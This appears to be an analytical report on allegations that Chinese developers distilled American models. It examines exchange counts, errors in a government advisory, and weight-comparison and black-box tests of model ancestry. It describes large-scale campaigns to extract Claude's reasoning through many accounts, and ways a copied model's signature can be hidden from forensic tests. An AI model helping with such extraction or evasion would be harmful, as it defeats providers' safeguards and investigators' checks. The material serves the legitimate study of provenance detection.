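| 10 September | Anthropic | Moonshot | Over 23 million | 5,380 for relaying | May to July |
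| 10 September | Anthropic | DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | – | 14 days in July |
| 10 September | Anthropic | Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day operation | 17 days in June and July |
| 10 September | Anthropic | Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 20 days in March and April |
| 10 September | Anthropic | SenseTime and MiniMax | – | – | – |
| 30 September | OpenAI | Moonshot, for a "core cluster" | 16,000 on 24 and 25 July | Over 4,000 on those two days; over 15,000 overall | 1 to 28 July |

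### Why the two Alibaba figures can't be added

Anthropic's June figure for Alibaba covers the 45 days from 22 April to 5 June, and its September figure covers May to July, so the two periods overlap by 36 days. If Alibaba sent the 28.8 million exchanges in the June figure at an even rate, about 23 million fall within both periods, and only the 5.8 million or so from the last nine days of April add to the September figure. The combined total would then be about 157 million rather than 180 million. This is an estimate, because Anthropic doesn't explain how the counts relate.

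The two exchange counts are compatible. At least 122 million of the 151 million exchanges must have come in the 56 days after 5 June, no matter how the June exchanges were distributed. That is an average of 2.2 to 2.7 million a day, which fits Anthropic's reported peak of nearly 3 million.

The account counts are harder to reconcile. Anthropic reported more than 25,000 accounts in June, but in September it reported nearly 5,000 for the first pool and no figure for the second. Perhaps the second pool was much larger, or the June figure included many accounts that Anthropic had already banned and Alibaba had replaced.

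Anthropic's February and September figures cover separate periods and total about 206 million exchanges. Not every exchange produced a separate training example. One of the accused companies sent more than 12,000 requests to test which techniques would extract Claude's reasoning, and Claude rejected the vast majority. Zhipu allegedly used most of its exchanges to clean material it had already collected, so several exchanges could have gone into one finished example.

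### From collecting answers to training on them

A provider's records can show that somebody received an answer. To establish that a model descends from Claude, an investigator also needs evidence that a developer saved Claude's answers, trained on them and released the resulting model. Rival developers have other reasons to send many requests, such as comparing models or writing software. The US agencies themselves say that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, for internal software development.

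Occasionally the requests may also contain evidence about the training. Anthropic says SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation pipeline and launch and monitor training runs. Such exchanges could identify both the training data and the student model, which would make them some of the best evidence a provider could hold. Anthropic hasn't published the SenseTime exchanges, so an auditor should ask to see them.

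Anthropic's evidence for its other claims about training varies. It says that Alibaba used the transcripts to help train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, and it describes a pipeline that converted Claude's reasoning into training data, but it doesn't explain how it established that the data reached those three versions. It is more tentative about Xiaomi, which it says "may have" offered a free trial of its MiMo-V2-Pro model to gather developers' sessions for replay through Claude. Its main evidence for that motive is that most of the replaying began as the trial was ending, but the timing would have been the same if Xiaomi had thought of the idea only after seeing the data.

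The US agencies go further, concluding from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "critical core" of the companies' AI development. That doesn't follow, because the number of answers a company collects doesn't determine how much those answers contribute to its models. DeepSeek trained its six openly declared distilled models on about 800,000 examples, whereas Anthropic attributes about 190 times as many exchanges to Alibaba in three months. Alibaba could therefore have collected far more than it used. Anthropic's February count for DeepSeek was only 150,000 exchanges, though Anthropic can count only requests that reached Claude and that it could attribute.

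### The advisory's lists of teachers

The advisory says DeepSeek distilled 12 American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. Several of those American models did not exist for most of that period. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 that month and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September.

Most of the models on the list also came out too late to have been used in training the original R1, which DeepSeek released in January 2025. Claude 3.7 came out the following month, and the previews of Gemini 2.5 came out in the spring. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are clearly old enough. The advisory also names a "GPT-4 Mini" and a "GPT-4 Nano", which don't match any OpenAI model names. If the agencies meant GPT-4.1 mini and nano, those are too recent as well.

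Later versions of DeepSeek's models could explain part of this. DeepSeek updated V3 in March 2025 and R1 in May, then released V3.1 in August and V3.2 late in the year. The May version of R1 could have been trained on outputs from Claude 3.7 or the Gemini previews. If the agencies use "V3" for the whole series, that would include V3.2, which could have been trained on outputs from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. But then the collection must have continued well past mid-2025, so the advisory's end date would be wrong. The agencies may have combined lists from different periods. The advisory's summary gives only a starting date.

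The distinction matters for the advisory's claim that DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. DeepSeek gave that figure for the original V3, which it released in December 2024. Most of the listed teachers, including GPT-5, didn't exist yet, so data from them can't have been a hidden cost of that model.

The list for Moonshot has a different problem, because it includes GPT-oss-20b. OpenAI published that model's weights under a permissive licence, so Moonshot could have run it on its own computers without an OpenAI account. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) classes distillation from an open model under a permissive licence as authorised. The advisory nevertheless includes GPT-oss-20b in what it describes as malicious activity, and doesn't explain how the agencies know that Moonshot used it. OpenAI's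 records wouldn't show that use if Moonshot ran the model itself.

The naming is careless in other places too. "Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image" and "Nano Banana" appear as separate teachers of Moonshot's models, but they are two names for the same Google model. Claude Code appears among MiniMax's teachers, although it is a tool that runs Claude models. The agencies also say MiniMax used Gemini 3 Pro to improve its M2 model, but Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, a few weeks after the first M2. The agencies may mean a later version of M2.

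The advisory and Anthropic's report also differ over Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's top generally available model. The agencies say that Moonshot extracted "significant" Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3. Anthropic, reporting two days later, says that only one of its distillation cases involved Fable. The only attempt on Fable it describes is Zhipu's, and its account of Moonshot mentions only Opus by name. The report doesn't confirm the agencies' claim, though Anthropic may have left something out.

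A regulator or buyer therefore shouldn't use the advisory alone to establish which teacher contributed to which version of a student, although the companies may still have distilled American models.

### What the accused have said

Many of the replies have come from the Chinese government. Its embassy called the White House's April claims "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. The Commerce Ministry rejected the advisory on 9 September, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). These general denials don't address the accounts or staff details that Anthropic says it found, but Anthropic hasn't published enough for anyone to rebut its claims in detail.

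DeepSeek's R1 paper gives a more specific explanation, that V3 may have learned from OpenAI's answers on ordinary web pages. This is relevant to the earliest allegations but doesn't explain the collection from Claude that Anthropic dates to July 2026.

Moonshot denied in July that it had created Kimi K3 by distillation, Tom's Hardware reports. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models. OpenAI's accusation in September doesn't contradict Moonshot's denial, because it concerns "not necessarily successful" attempts to extract reasoning. Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI* raises the possibility that the campaign helped to train K3, but gives the model's release date as 16 July. The campaign's busiest days came more than a week later, so requests from those days can't have contributed to the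 initial release of K3.

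## Testing two models' weights for common ancestry

When developers publish their models' weights, an investigator can compare two models directly, without any provider's records, and anyone who downloads both models can repeat the comparison. It can reveal weight ancestry because every model starts training from random numbers, and a copy keeps traces of the particular numbers its ancestor started from.

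### Why independently trained models have unrelated weights

A language model is a stack of blocks, often 30 or more, and each block contains thousands of neurons. A neuron multiplies its inputs by its incoming weights, adds up the products, applies a simple function and passes the result on through its outgoing weights. Before training, the developer sets these weights at random, and nothing determines which neuron will do which job. Neuron 17 in one model and neuron 17 in another will usually do different jobs, even if both models train on the same text.

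A block adds up its neurons' contributions, so their order does not affect what it computes. If someone swaps two neurons along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, the model still gives the same answers. Two models can therefore behave alike yet show no resemblance when an investigator compares their weights position by position. Fine-tuning, however, only adjusts existing weights, so neuron 17 in the new model is still recognisably neuron 17 from the old one.

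Comparing models' behaviour can give the wrong answer about their ancestry. In *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025), Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues compared the next-token probabilities of Meta's Llama 2 7B with those of several other models. Llama 2's probabilities were closer to those of Amber, which was trained from scratch, than to those of CodeLlama, which descends from Llama 2.

### A permutation test, step by step

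Zhu and colleagues test the null hypothesis that two models' weights are statistically independent, which holds if each model started from its own random weights. The test has four steps:

1. Choose a statistic that measures how closely the weights match, such as the distance between them.
2. Compute it for the two models as they are.
3. Shuffle the neurons of the first model, moving each one together with its weights, and compute the statistic again. Repeat this *T* times.
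4. Count the shuffles that match the second model at least as well as the original order did, and call this number *k*.

The p-value is then

$$p = \frac{1 + k}{T + 1}$$

If the models are independent, the first model's original neuron order is random relative to the second model. It is therefore equally likely to rank anywhere among the shuffles, so 1% of independent pairs get a p-value of 0.01 or less. This false-positive rate is proved mathematically rather than estimated from test cases. The proof requires that the first model's random starting weights and training procedure treat all neurons in a block alike, which Zhu and colleagues say is true of standard methods. The test assumes nothing about how the second model was trained.

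In this made-up example of the calculation, models A, B and C each have four neurons, and each neuron has one incoming weight. B is a fine-tuned copy of A, and C is independent.

| Neuron | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 2 | −0.4 | −0.5 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.8 |
| 4 | −0.7 | −0.6 | −0.3 |

The squared differences between A and B add up to 0.04. Four neurons have only 24 possible orders, few enough to try them all. The best of the other 23 orders of A gives 0.10, so the p-value is 1/24, or about 0.04. The squared differences between A and C add up to 2.80, and 13 of the other orders give a smaller total. The p-value is therefore 14/24, or about 0.58, which is no evidence of a relationship.

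A block in Llama 2 7B has 11,008 neurons, too many to try every order, so the test uses a random sample of shuffles. With 99 shuffles, the p-value can't fall below 0.01. An auditor who compares a suspect model with 1,000 others needs smaller p-values than that, because about ten unrelated models would reach 0.01 by chance.

Zhu and colleagues get around this with a second statistic. They pair each neuron in one model with a neuron in the other so that the paired weights are as similar as possible overall, then check whether the partners have the same position. If *h* is the number of neurons and *d* is the difference between a neuron's position and its partner's, the Spearman rank correlation is

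$$r = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{h(h^2-1)}$$

If four neurons have partners 1, 2, 3 and 4, in that order, *r* is 1. If the partners are 3, 1, 4 and 2, the squared differences add up to 10 and *r* is 0. For independent models the pairing is effectively random, so a standard formula can convert *r* into a p-value without shuffling. With 11,008 neurons, an *r* of only 0.05 would arise by chance less than once in ten million comparisons. The test then combines the p-values from all the blocks.

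### How well the permutation test works

Zhu and colleagues tried this on 21 models with the Llama 7B architecture, whose developers had documented their ancestry. These make 210 pairs, 69 of them related. The neuron-pairing test gave an extremely small p-value for every related pair. One of the related models was Llemma, whose training had continued from Llama 2 for another 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as Llama 2 itself was trained on.

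They also trained two models that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their data. If similar training could make unrelated models look related, it should have done so here, but the p-values were spread widely, as expected for independent models. The lowest of the 16 was 0.027, and about one in 20 should fall below 0.05 by chance. The comparison stopped at 18 billion tokens, however, which is under 1% of the number used to train Llama 2.

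The test also found that Miqu, a leaked 70-billion-weight model from the French company Mistral, shares ancestry with Llama 2 70B. The p-value was vanishingly small, compared with 0.54 and 0.57 for two other models of similar design.

Reordering a copied model's neurons defeats this version of the test without changing the model's answers. Zhu and colleagues built a more robust version for blocks where each neuron has two sets of incoming weights. It matches one model's neurons to the other's twice, once using each set of weights, and checks whether the two matchings agree. Reordering moves both sets together, so the matchings still agree. The p-values no longer have a mathematical guarantee, but across 141 pairs of independent models they behaved as p-values should. The robust test still detected common ancestry after Zhu and colleagues replaced the neurons in any one block with newly trained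 ones.

This version also works on models of different sizes. It identified the blocks of Llama 3.1 8B that Meta had used to make Llama 3.2 3B. The comparison involves 32 × 28 = 896 pairs of blocks, so the cutoff of 0.0001 would produce about 0.09 false matches on average.

A positive result shows that two models share an ancestor, but not which one came first. Both could descend from a third model that anyone may use, so an investigator still needs release dates and documentation.

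### Centred residual signatures

Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, compute a signature for each block that doesn't depend on the order of its neurons, so they don't need to pair neurons across the two models.

A block computes a correction and adds it to its input, a design called a residual connection. Thakur and Khoury multiply the matrix of outgoing weights by the matrix of incoming weights, which gives a square matrix *M* with *d* rows. Reordering the neurons leaves *M* unchanged, and so does rescaling them. For example, a neuron with incoming weight 2 and outgoing weight 3 contributes 6 to the product, and it still contributes 6 if the first weight doubles and the second halves.

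*M* can't serve as a fingerprint yet, because training gives all such models a similar pattern along the diagonal. The centring step removes it by subtracting the average diagonal entry from the diagonal:

$$R = M - \frac{\operatorname{tr}(M)}{d}\, I$$

Here tr(*M*) is the sum of the diagonal entries and *I* is the identity matrix. If *M* has rows (−3, 1) and (2, −1), the average diagonal entry is −2, so *R* has rows (−1, 1) and (2, 1). Thakur and Khoury scale each *R* to length 1, match the two models' blocks and average the cosine similarities of the matched pairs. Identical models score 1 and unrelated ones close to 0. The cutoff is the highest score among the control models, which are believed to be unrelated.

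The main language-model test used small models of about 30 million weights, trained on children's stories.

| How the second model was made | Pairs | Average score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantised (weights stored less precisely) | 6 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Fine-tuned through a small add-on, then merged into the weights | 3 | 0.998 | 0.996 |
| Fine-tuned directly | 3 | 0.980 | 0.980 |
| Pruned (30–70% of weights set to zero) | 9 | 0.937 | 0.855 |
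| Distilled into new random weights | 3 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Trained independently | 21 | 0.003 | 0.000 |

The highest score for any unrelated pair was 0.004, so the test made no errors on these 45 pairs. It also correctly ranked every blend of two models made by averaging their weights in various proportions, though that separate experiment used even smaller networks that weren't language models.

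Perfect results on so few models don't establish a low error rate. Even if the 21 related pairs were independent, finding all of them would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 13%, and they aren't independent, because they come from only three original models. For this reason, Thakur and Khoury don't claim a false-positive rate. With *n* independent controls, the smallest p-value their method can give is 1/(*n* + 1), which is 0.125 for the seven controls in their test on public Llama 2 models.

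In that test, Llama 2's chat version scored 0.995, Vicuna 0.996 and CodeLlama 0.336. CodeLlama's lower score shows how much extensive further training can weaken the signature. All seven controls scored below 0.00005 according to the text, though the accompanying table lists one at 0.0004. Both figures are far below CodeLlama's. But the cutoff doesn't carry over to other architectures. Unrelated networks in one of the non-language experiments scored as high as 0.20, so an auditor needs controls with the same architecture as the suspect.

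Thakur and Khoury then disguised related models by reordering and rescaling neurons without changing what the models computed. Their score still separated related pairs from unrelated ones perfectly. Cosine similarity between the weights had done just as well on undisguised models, but it fell by more than 93% when they reordered the neurons in fine-tuned versions of four public models.

Someone who knows about the signature can also train a model to hide it. On a small non-language network, this reduced the score to the level of an unrelated model while increasing the error by only 1.5%. Getting the score reliably below that level increased the error by 12%. A low score therefore doesn't prove independence if the developer has a motive to hide the ancestry. The method also requires both models to have the same number of blocks and the same width.

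### Solar Open and GLM: how a shared architecture can mislead

Simpler measures of similarity can make unrelated models look related. One reason is that the weights of models with the same architecture tend to converge on a shared set of directions, as *Who Built This Model?* (2026) describes. Another is that some weights start from the same value in every model, which led to a false alarm in South Korea.

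On 1 January 2026 Ko Suk-hyun, chief executive of Sionic AI, claimed on LinkedIn that Upstage had derived its Solar Open 100B model from Zhipu's GLM-4.5-Air. According to KoreaTechDesk, he had found a cosine similarity of 96.8% between the two models' LayerNorm weights, which rescale the numbers passing through each block. The claim was serious because Upstage was taking part in a government-supported project that required models trained from scratch, as The Asia Business Daily reported.

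Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, held a public session the next day for about 70 people from industry and government. Digital Today reported that he showed training logs and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) and called the similarity a statistical illusion. He said a developer training from scratch may borrow ideas from another model's architecture, but not its trained weights. He also pointed out that the LayerNorm weights make up only about 0.0004% of the model, according to The Asia Business Daily.

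LayerNorm weights usually start at 1 and mostly stay positive, so any two sets of them point in roughly the same direction. For example, the weights (0.8, 1.0, 1.2, 1.0) and (1.2, 1.0, 0.8, 1.0) have a cosine similarity of 0.96, even though one set is high where the other is low. Their Pearson correlation, which subtracts each set's average first, is −1.

Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* applied this correction to the real models. For comparison, it also tested INTELLECT-3, which its developer fine-tuned from GLM-4.5-Air, and Microsoft's Phi, an independent control.

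| Pair | Cosine similarity | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GLM and INTELLECT-3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Solar and GLM | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| Solar and Phi | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| GLM and Phi | 0.99 | 0.02 |

Solar looks closer to Phi than to GLM by cosine similarity, though nobody had accused Upstage of copying Phi. Ko would have found the problem before publishing the accusation by testing a single control model. Sionic AI also compared every Solar layer with every GLM layer and found that matching layers were barely more similar (0.950) than mismatched ones (0.940).

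Sionic AI withdrew its earlier conclusion but did not declare Solar independent, because LayerNorm weights alone are too small a part of the model to settle the question. Upstage's checkpoints could be much better evidence. A model trained from scratch starts from random weights, so its earliest checkpoints shouldn't resemble GLM.

### Pangu and Qwen: a correlation without an agreed explanation

The earlier dispute over Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE is harder to judge. Soon after Huawei released it on 30 June 2025, a group calling itself the Honest AGI Community alleged that the model was derived from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) sets out the group's evidence.

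Yoon and colleagues computed the standard deviation of the weights in each of the four matrices of every layer's attention mechanism, which relates tokens to one another. This gave four curves across the layers of each model, and they correlated Pangu's curves with Qwen's. The four correlations ranged from 0.867 to 0.973 and averaged 0.927, whereas most other pairs of models fell between 0.3 and 0.7.

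Known descendants also had closely matching curves, including Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, which Alibaba made by upcycling. Upcycling converts an ordinary model into a mixture of experts, where only some of the neurons process each token. Yoon and colleagues think Huawei upcycled Qwen2.5-14B. The feed-forward layers of Huawei's model and Qwen2.5-14B also had similar curves.

Unlike the Solar accusation, this analysis used a centred correlation and included control models. But the standard deviation of a matrix's weights doesn't depend on their arrangement, so the method discards the arrangement of neurons that Zhu and colleagues rely on. This makes it resistant to reordering, but it also means two developers with similar training methods might produce similar curves without copying any weights. Correlations within the Qwen family ranged from 0.4 to 0.9. If some of the high values come from models that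 Alibaba trained separately, 0.927 is much less remarkable than it seems next to the usual range of 0.3 to 0.7.

*modelDNA* (2026) has since adopted the same measure as its main signal and treats scores above 0.9 as typical of derived models. It takes these reference values from Yoon and colleagues, so it doesn't independently confirm the values.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the allegation on 5 July, as Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* reported. The lab said it had trained the model from scratch on Huawei's Ascend hardware, not by continuing the training of another company's model. It acknowledged using open-source code but said it had followed the licences, according to The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*. Using open-source code would explain similar code but not similar weights. The group's analysis later disappeared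 from GitHub, which doesn't show that it was wrong. Some of the news coverage came from an interested party, since Alibaba owns the South China Morning Post, as the newspaper's *Huawei defends AI models as home-grown after whistle-blowers raise red flags* discloses.

The correlation justifies further investigation but doesn't prove copying. Because both companies published their weights, an independent group could adapt Zhu and colleagues' robust test to the two architectures. Huawei could also release its earliest checkpoints, which should show no trace of Qwen if Huawei's account is correct.

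### Why distillation leaves no trace in a weight comparison

Weight tests need both models' weights, so outsiders can't use them on models available only through an API. A company can compare its own private weights with a rival's published ones, but this won't detect whether the rival's model was trained on outputs from the company's model. *modelDNA* calls distillation "invisible to weight forensics by construction". A student with its own random starting weights has its own arrangement of neurons, and the teacher's text carries no information about how the teacher's neurons are arranged.

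The distilled students in Thakur and Khoury's experiment scored 0.002, no higher than independent models, which is the correct result for a test of weight ancestry. Zhu and colleagues likewise count a student trained from new random weights as independent of its teacher, no matter how closely it imitates the teacher's answers. Thakur and Khoury's students weren't especially close imitations, however, agreeing with their teachers' top choice of next token about 79% of the time, only 1.4 percentage points more than independently trained models did.

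If the student starts from existing weights, the test detects only where those weights came from. A comparison would connect DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B to Llama but not to its teacher, DeepSeek-R1. Anthropic could compare Claude's weights with those of Kimi K2.5, and a match would suggest that someone had copied Claude's weights, which is a different accusation from distillation. The lack of a match wouldn't be evidence against distillation, because the weights wouldn't match even if Moonshot had trained Kimi on Claude's answers. To investigate distillation, an auditor has to examine Kimi's answers or obtain records of its training.

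## Testing a model's answers for signs of its teacher

Many commercial models are available only through an API, so an outside investigator has little besides their answers to examine. A black-box test checks those answers for signs of ancestry. In principle it could find a teacher, which a comparison of weights can't do, because a student picks up some of its teacher's behaviour even when the two share no weights. But researchers have designed most black-box tests to find copied weights.

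Whether two models share weights is a separate question from whether one taught the other. A black-box test for shared weights, like a direct weight comparison, should link DeepSeek's Llama-based students to Llama and not to their teacher, DeepSeek-R1. A careless reader could take that correct result as proof that nobody had distilled DeepSeek-R1.

An investigator starts with a suspect, the model under investigation, and one or more candidates, the models it may descend from.

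| Method | What a positive result indicates | Needed from the candidate | Needed from the suspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing next tokens, with control models as a baseline | Shared weights or similar training data | Next tokens for a set of prompts | Next tokens for the same prompts |
| Looking for shared mistakes on exam questions | Shared weights | Token probabilities | Text answers |
| Correlating text likelihood with training order | Shared weights | The order of its training data | Token probabilities, or estimates from many text answers |
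| Comparing lists of likely next tokens | Shared weights, similar training data or both | Ranked next tokens | Ranked next tokens |
| Tracing sentences to a known teacher | Which sentences the teacher helps to explain | Token probabilities | Token probabilities, plus those of the model it started from |
| Reading a mark placed in the teacher's answers | Training on the marked text | The secret key to the mark | Text answers or token probabilities |

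### When a model claims to be ChatGPT or Claude

The simplest evidence, which requires no statistics, is a chatbot introducing itself as another company's model, such as ChatGPT or Claude. A student model can learn this from its teacher because some of the teacher's answers contain the teacher's name. But a model can also give the wrong name for other reasons.

A model can learn to call itself ChatGPT from ordinary web text, even if its developer never sent OpenAI a request. Web text can include other models' answers, as V3's pre-training data did. Journalists and bloggers have also written a great deal about ChatGPT, so "ChatGPT" may be the most likely continuation of "I am an AI assistant called".

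The text that surrounds a customer's request can also affect which name a model gives. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) quotes the instruction that Qwen2.5's chat software adds by default, which begins "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud." If a company removes or rewrites that line, the model may give a different name although its weights are unchanged. Such an instruction can also hide a teacher, since a student distilled from Claude would probably call itself Qwen if told that it was Qwen. And if a company is relaying requests to Claude, as Anthropic alleges of Moonshot, a reply that claims to come from Claude may be accurate without showing that anyone trained a model on Claude's output.

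How strongly a model's claim to be ChatGPT suggests distillation depends on how much more often distilled models make that claim than other models do. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the models distilled from ChatGPT sometimes used its name, and a third of the models not distilled from it did too. The claim would then multiply the odds of distillation by only 1.5. To measure the real rates, an investigator would have to ask control models of a similar age the same question many times, with the same surrounding instructions.

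### Agreement with a candidate and with control models

A more systematic approach is to count how often two models give the same answer, as Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena did in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025). According to Zhang and colleagues, their test measures how often the candidate and the suspect choose the same next token, and uses independently trained control models as a baseline.

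Suppose a suspect agrees with a candidate on 560 of 1,000 prompts, and with the most similar control model on 500. If an investigator treats these as two independent counts, the pooled agreement rate is 0.53 and the test statistic is

$$z = \frac{0.56 - 0.50}{\sqrt{2 \times 0.53 \times 0.47 / 1000}} \approx 2.7$$

A difference this large in the candidate's favour would arise by chance about four times in a thousand (*p* ≈ 0.004). That would be convincing if the investigator had tested only one candidate. With 20 candidates there are 20 chances of a false match, so the investigator has to divide the usual threshold of 0.05 by 20. The result is not significant, because its *p*-value is above the corrected threshold of 0.0025.

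Treating the counts as independent is wrong, however, because both come from the same prompts. Almost every competent model gives the same next word for "The capital of France is", and such prompts add to both counts without helping to separate the candidate from the control. A paired test ignores them. It uses only the *b* prompts on which the suspect agrees with the candidate alone and the *c* prompts on which it agrees with the control alone:

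$$z = \frac{b - c}{\sqrt{b + c}}$$

If the suspect agrees with both models on 450 prompts, then *b* is 110 and *c* is 50, so *z* is about 4.7 and *p* is about one in a million, well below the corrected threshold. If it agrees with both on only 300, then *b* is 260 and *c* is 200, so *z* is about 2.8 and *p* is about 0.0026, just above the threshold. The totals are 560 and 500 in both cases, so an auditor who receives only the totals can't tell which case applies and should ask for the results on each prompt.

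Even a tiny p-value shows only that the suspect resembles the candidate more than it resembles the control. With 10,000 prompts, a gap of two percentage points would pass the corrected threshold, and a slight overlap in training data could easily cause such a gap. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* that models trained separately on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its real descendant, and they consider similarity tests unreliable for this reason. The controls therefore need to match the candidate in age, size and languages as closely as possible.

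The format of the prompts can also spoil the comparison. Zhang and colleagues ran the agreement test on 770 pairs of models and measured its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen related pair scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated one. The test scored 0.556, where guessing gives 0.5. With the cutoff set to flag 1% of unrelated pairs, it flagged only 19% of related ones. In many pairs, a pre-trained model received the bare prompt while a chat model received the same prompt with conversation markers and instructions added. When every model received the bare prompt, the AUC rose to 0.988. Zhang and colleagues were promoting a competing method, but they published the condition in which the older test did better than theirs. An outsider testing a commercial API usually can't remove the added markers and instructions.

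### Inherited mistakes

The competing method, Stemma, reduces this problem by comparing choices instead of wording. It takes its name from the study of manuscripts, where scholars work out how copies are related from the variants they have inherited. The test has three steps:

1. Give the candidate 3,000 multiple-choice exam questions, each with its options in four different orders.
2. Keep the questions on which the candidate favours one particular wrong option in more than half of the orders, and on which an unrelated model seldom picks that option. From these, choose the 40 that combine the clearest preference with the rarest mistake.
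3. Put the 40 questions to the suspect, again in four orders, and count how many of its 160 answers repeat the candidate's mistake.

Correct answers are poor evidence that two models are related, since any good model gives them. As an illustration, Zhang and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B with its chat version and with Qwen3-1.7B, which they count as unrelated. On 40 random questions, the chat version matched Qwen2.5-7B's answers 32 times and Qwen3-1.7B matched them 21 times. On the 40 selected questions, the chat version matched 39 times and Qwen3-1.7B 10 times.

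On the 770 pairs, which come from 56 public models of up to 14 billion weights, Stemma reached an AUC of 0.967. With the cutoff set to flag 1% of unrelated pairs, it found 86 of the 98 related pairs (87.8%) and falsely flagged about 7 of the 672 unrelated ones. On a second set of 1,260 pairs, which varied the system instructions, the sampling settings and whether the model could consult documents, Stemma found 93.5% of the related pairs at the same false-positive rate. But the 1% rate applies to each comparison, so an investigator who tests 20 unrelated candidates has about an 18% chance of at least one false match, if the errors are independent.

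These are error rates for finding shared weights. The test set contains distilled students, but Zhang and colleagues group each one with the model that supplied its weights. One student, for example, has Mistral's weights and learned from a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, so they count it as related to the Mistral models and unrelated to the Qwen ones. None of the students' teachers is among the 56 models, so the results don't show whether a teacher's mistakes survive distillation.

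The investigator needs the candidate's token probabilities to choose the questions, but needs only text from the suspect. OpenAI could therefore look for copies of its own models this way, and anyone could look for copies of an open-weight model. Zhang and colleagues assume that the suspect's operator doesn't recognise the questions and change the answers. They also warn against using a Stemma score as the sole basis for an accusation.

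### The order of the training data

The test by Kuditipudi and colleagues avoids the problem of similar training data. It relies on the fact that language models remember text from late in their training somewhat better than text from early on. Developers normally shuffle their training data at random, so text from late in one model's training should be no more predictable to an unrelated model than text from early on, even if both trained on exactly the same collection.

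The developer of the candidate measures the likelihood the suspect model assigns to each of a large sample of training passages, then computes the rank correlation between likelihood and position in the training order. Because the order was random, a standard formula converts the correlation into an exact p-value. The correlations are typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many passages. At this size, *z* is roughly the correlation times the square root of the number of passages. A correlation of 0.01 gives *z* = 1 with 10,000 passages, which is too weak to count as evidence, but *z* = 10 with a million. Some passages are easy for every model, so subtracting the likelihoods from a known independent model removes some of the noise and cuts the number of queries about tenfold.

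Kuditipudi and colleagues tested this method on more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo, two families of models whose developers have published their training data in order. The p-value was at most one in 100 million for all but six. Most of the exceptions among the Pythia descendants had also become much worse at predicting ordinary text. The method also uncovered a labelling error. A widely used Pythia model is documented as trained on data without duplicates, but it showed no trace of that data's order and a very strong trace of the order of the version with duplicates (*p* about 10⁻⁶⁰).

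A variant for APIs that return only text estimates the probabilities from sampled answers, and it also gave low p-values. The greater obstacle is that normally only the candidate's developer knows the training order. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer could reveal the order for part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles, so that an outsider could repeat the test.

The results concern copied weights. One of the fine-tuned Pythia models was, judging by its name, trained on ShareGPT, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. The test linked the model firmly to Pythia, but linking it to ChatGPT would require other evidence. OpenAI could run the test with its own training order, but the results for Pythia and OLMo don't show whether the test would work on a student trained only on another model's answers.

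Kuditipudi and colleagues also tested text on its own. They repeated the last part of a model's training with the data in a different order, then checked whether the text was more likely under the original model than under the retrained copies. With 640 tokens written by an OLMo model with 7 billion weights, the median p-value was 0.0014, though the p-values varied widely because there were only two retrained copies. If an investigator obtained a developer's fine-tuning data, for example through a court order, a test like this might identify the model that wrote it.

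### TokenPrint and the cluster of Chinese models

*TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) tests whether students' answers are more like their known teacher's than like other models'. It compares two models at a time on 250 unfinished sentences, such as "The capital of Burkina Faso is". For each sentence, it lists each model's 20 most likely next tokens, then divides the number of tokens on both lists by the number on at least one. If the lists share 10 tokens, they contain 30 different tokens in total, so their overlap is 0.33. The score is the average overlap across all the sentences.

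Wu and colleagues also calculated and subtracted the overlap between lists for different sentences, since it reflects only common words and a shared vocabulary. They used 32 open-weight models with documented relationships.

| Relationship | Pairs | Average overlap | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same training data, no shared weights | 3 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| One fine-tuned from the other | 3 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
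| Different sizes in the same family | 36 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Successive generations from one developer | 30 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| No documented relationship | 418 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

Models that shared data but no weights scored slightly higher than models that shared weights. Each of those rows has only three pairs, but models that other organisations trained on the same data, with other designs, also scored far above unrelated ones. A high score therefore can't show that anyone copied weights.

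The method is better at narrowing the search. Wu and colleagues ranked 33 possible ancestors for each of five students distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The true ancestor, the model that had supplied the student's weights, came first once and second four times. But some model always ranks first, even when the true ancestor is not on the list. When the researchers removed the true ancestor, another model from the same developer came first in all five cases.

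The overlap predicts whether two models belong to the same family with an AUC of 0.90. The AUC is 0.87 if an API reveals only the five most likely tokens, the number of alternatives that OpenAI's API offered in 2023.
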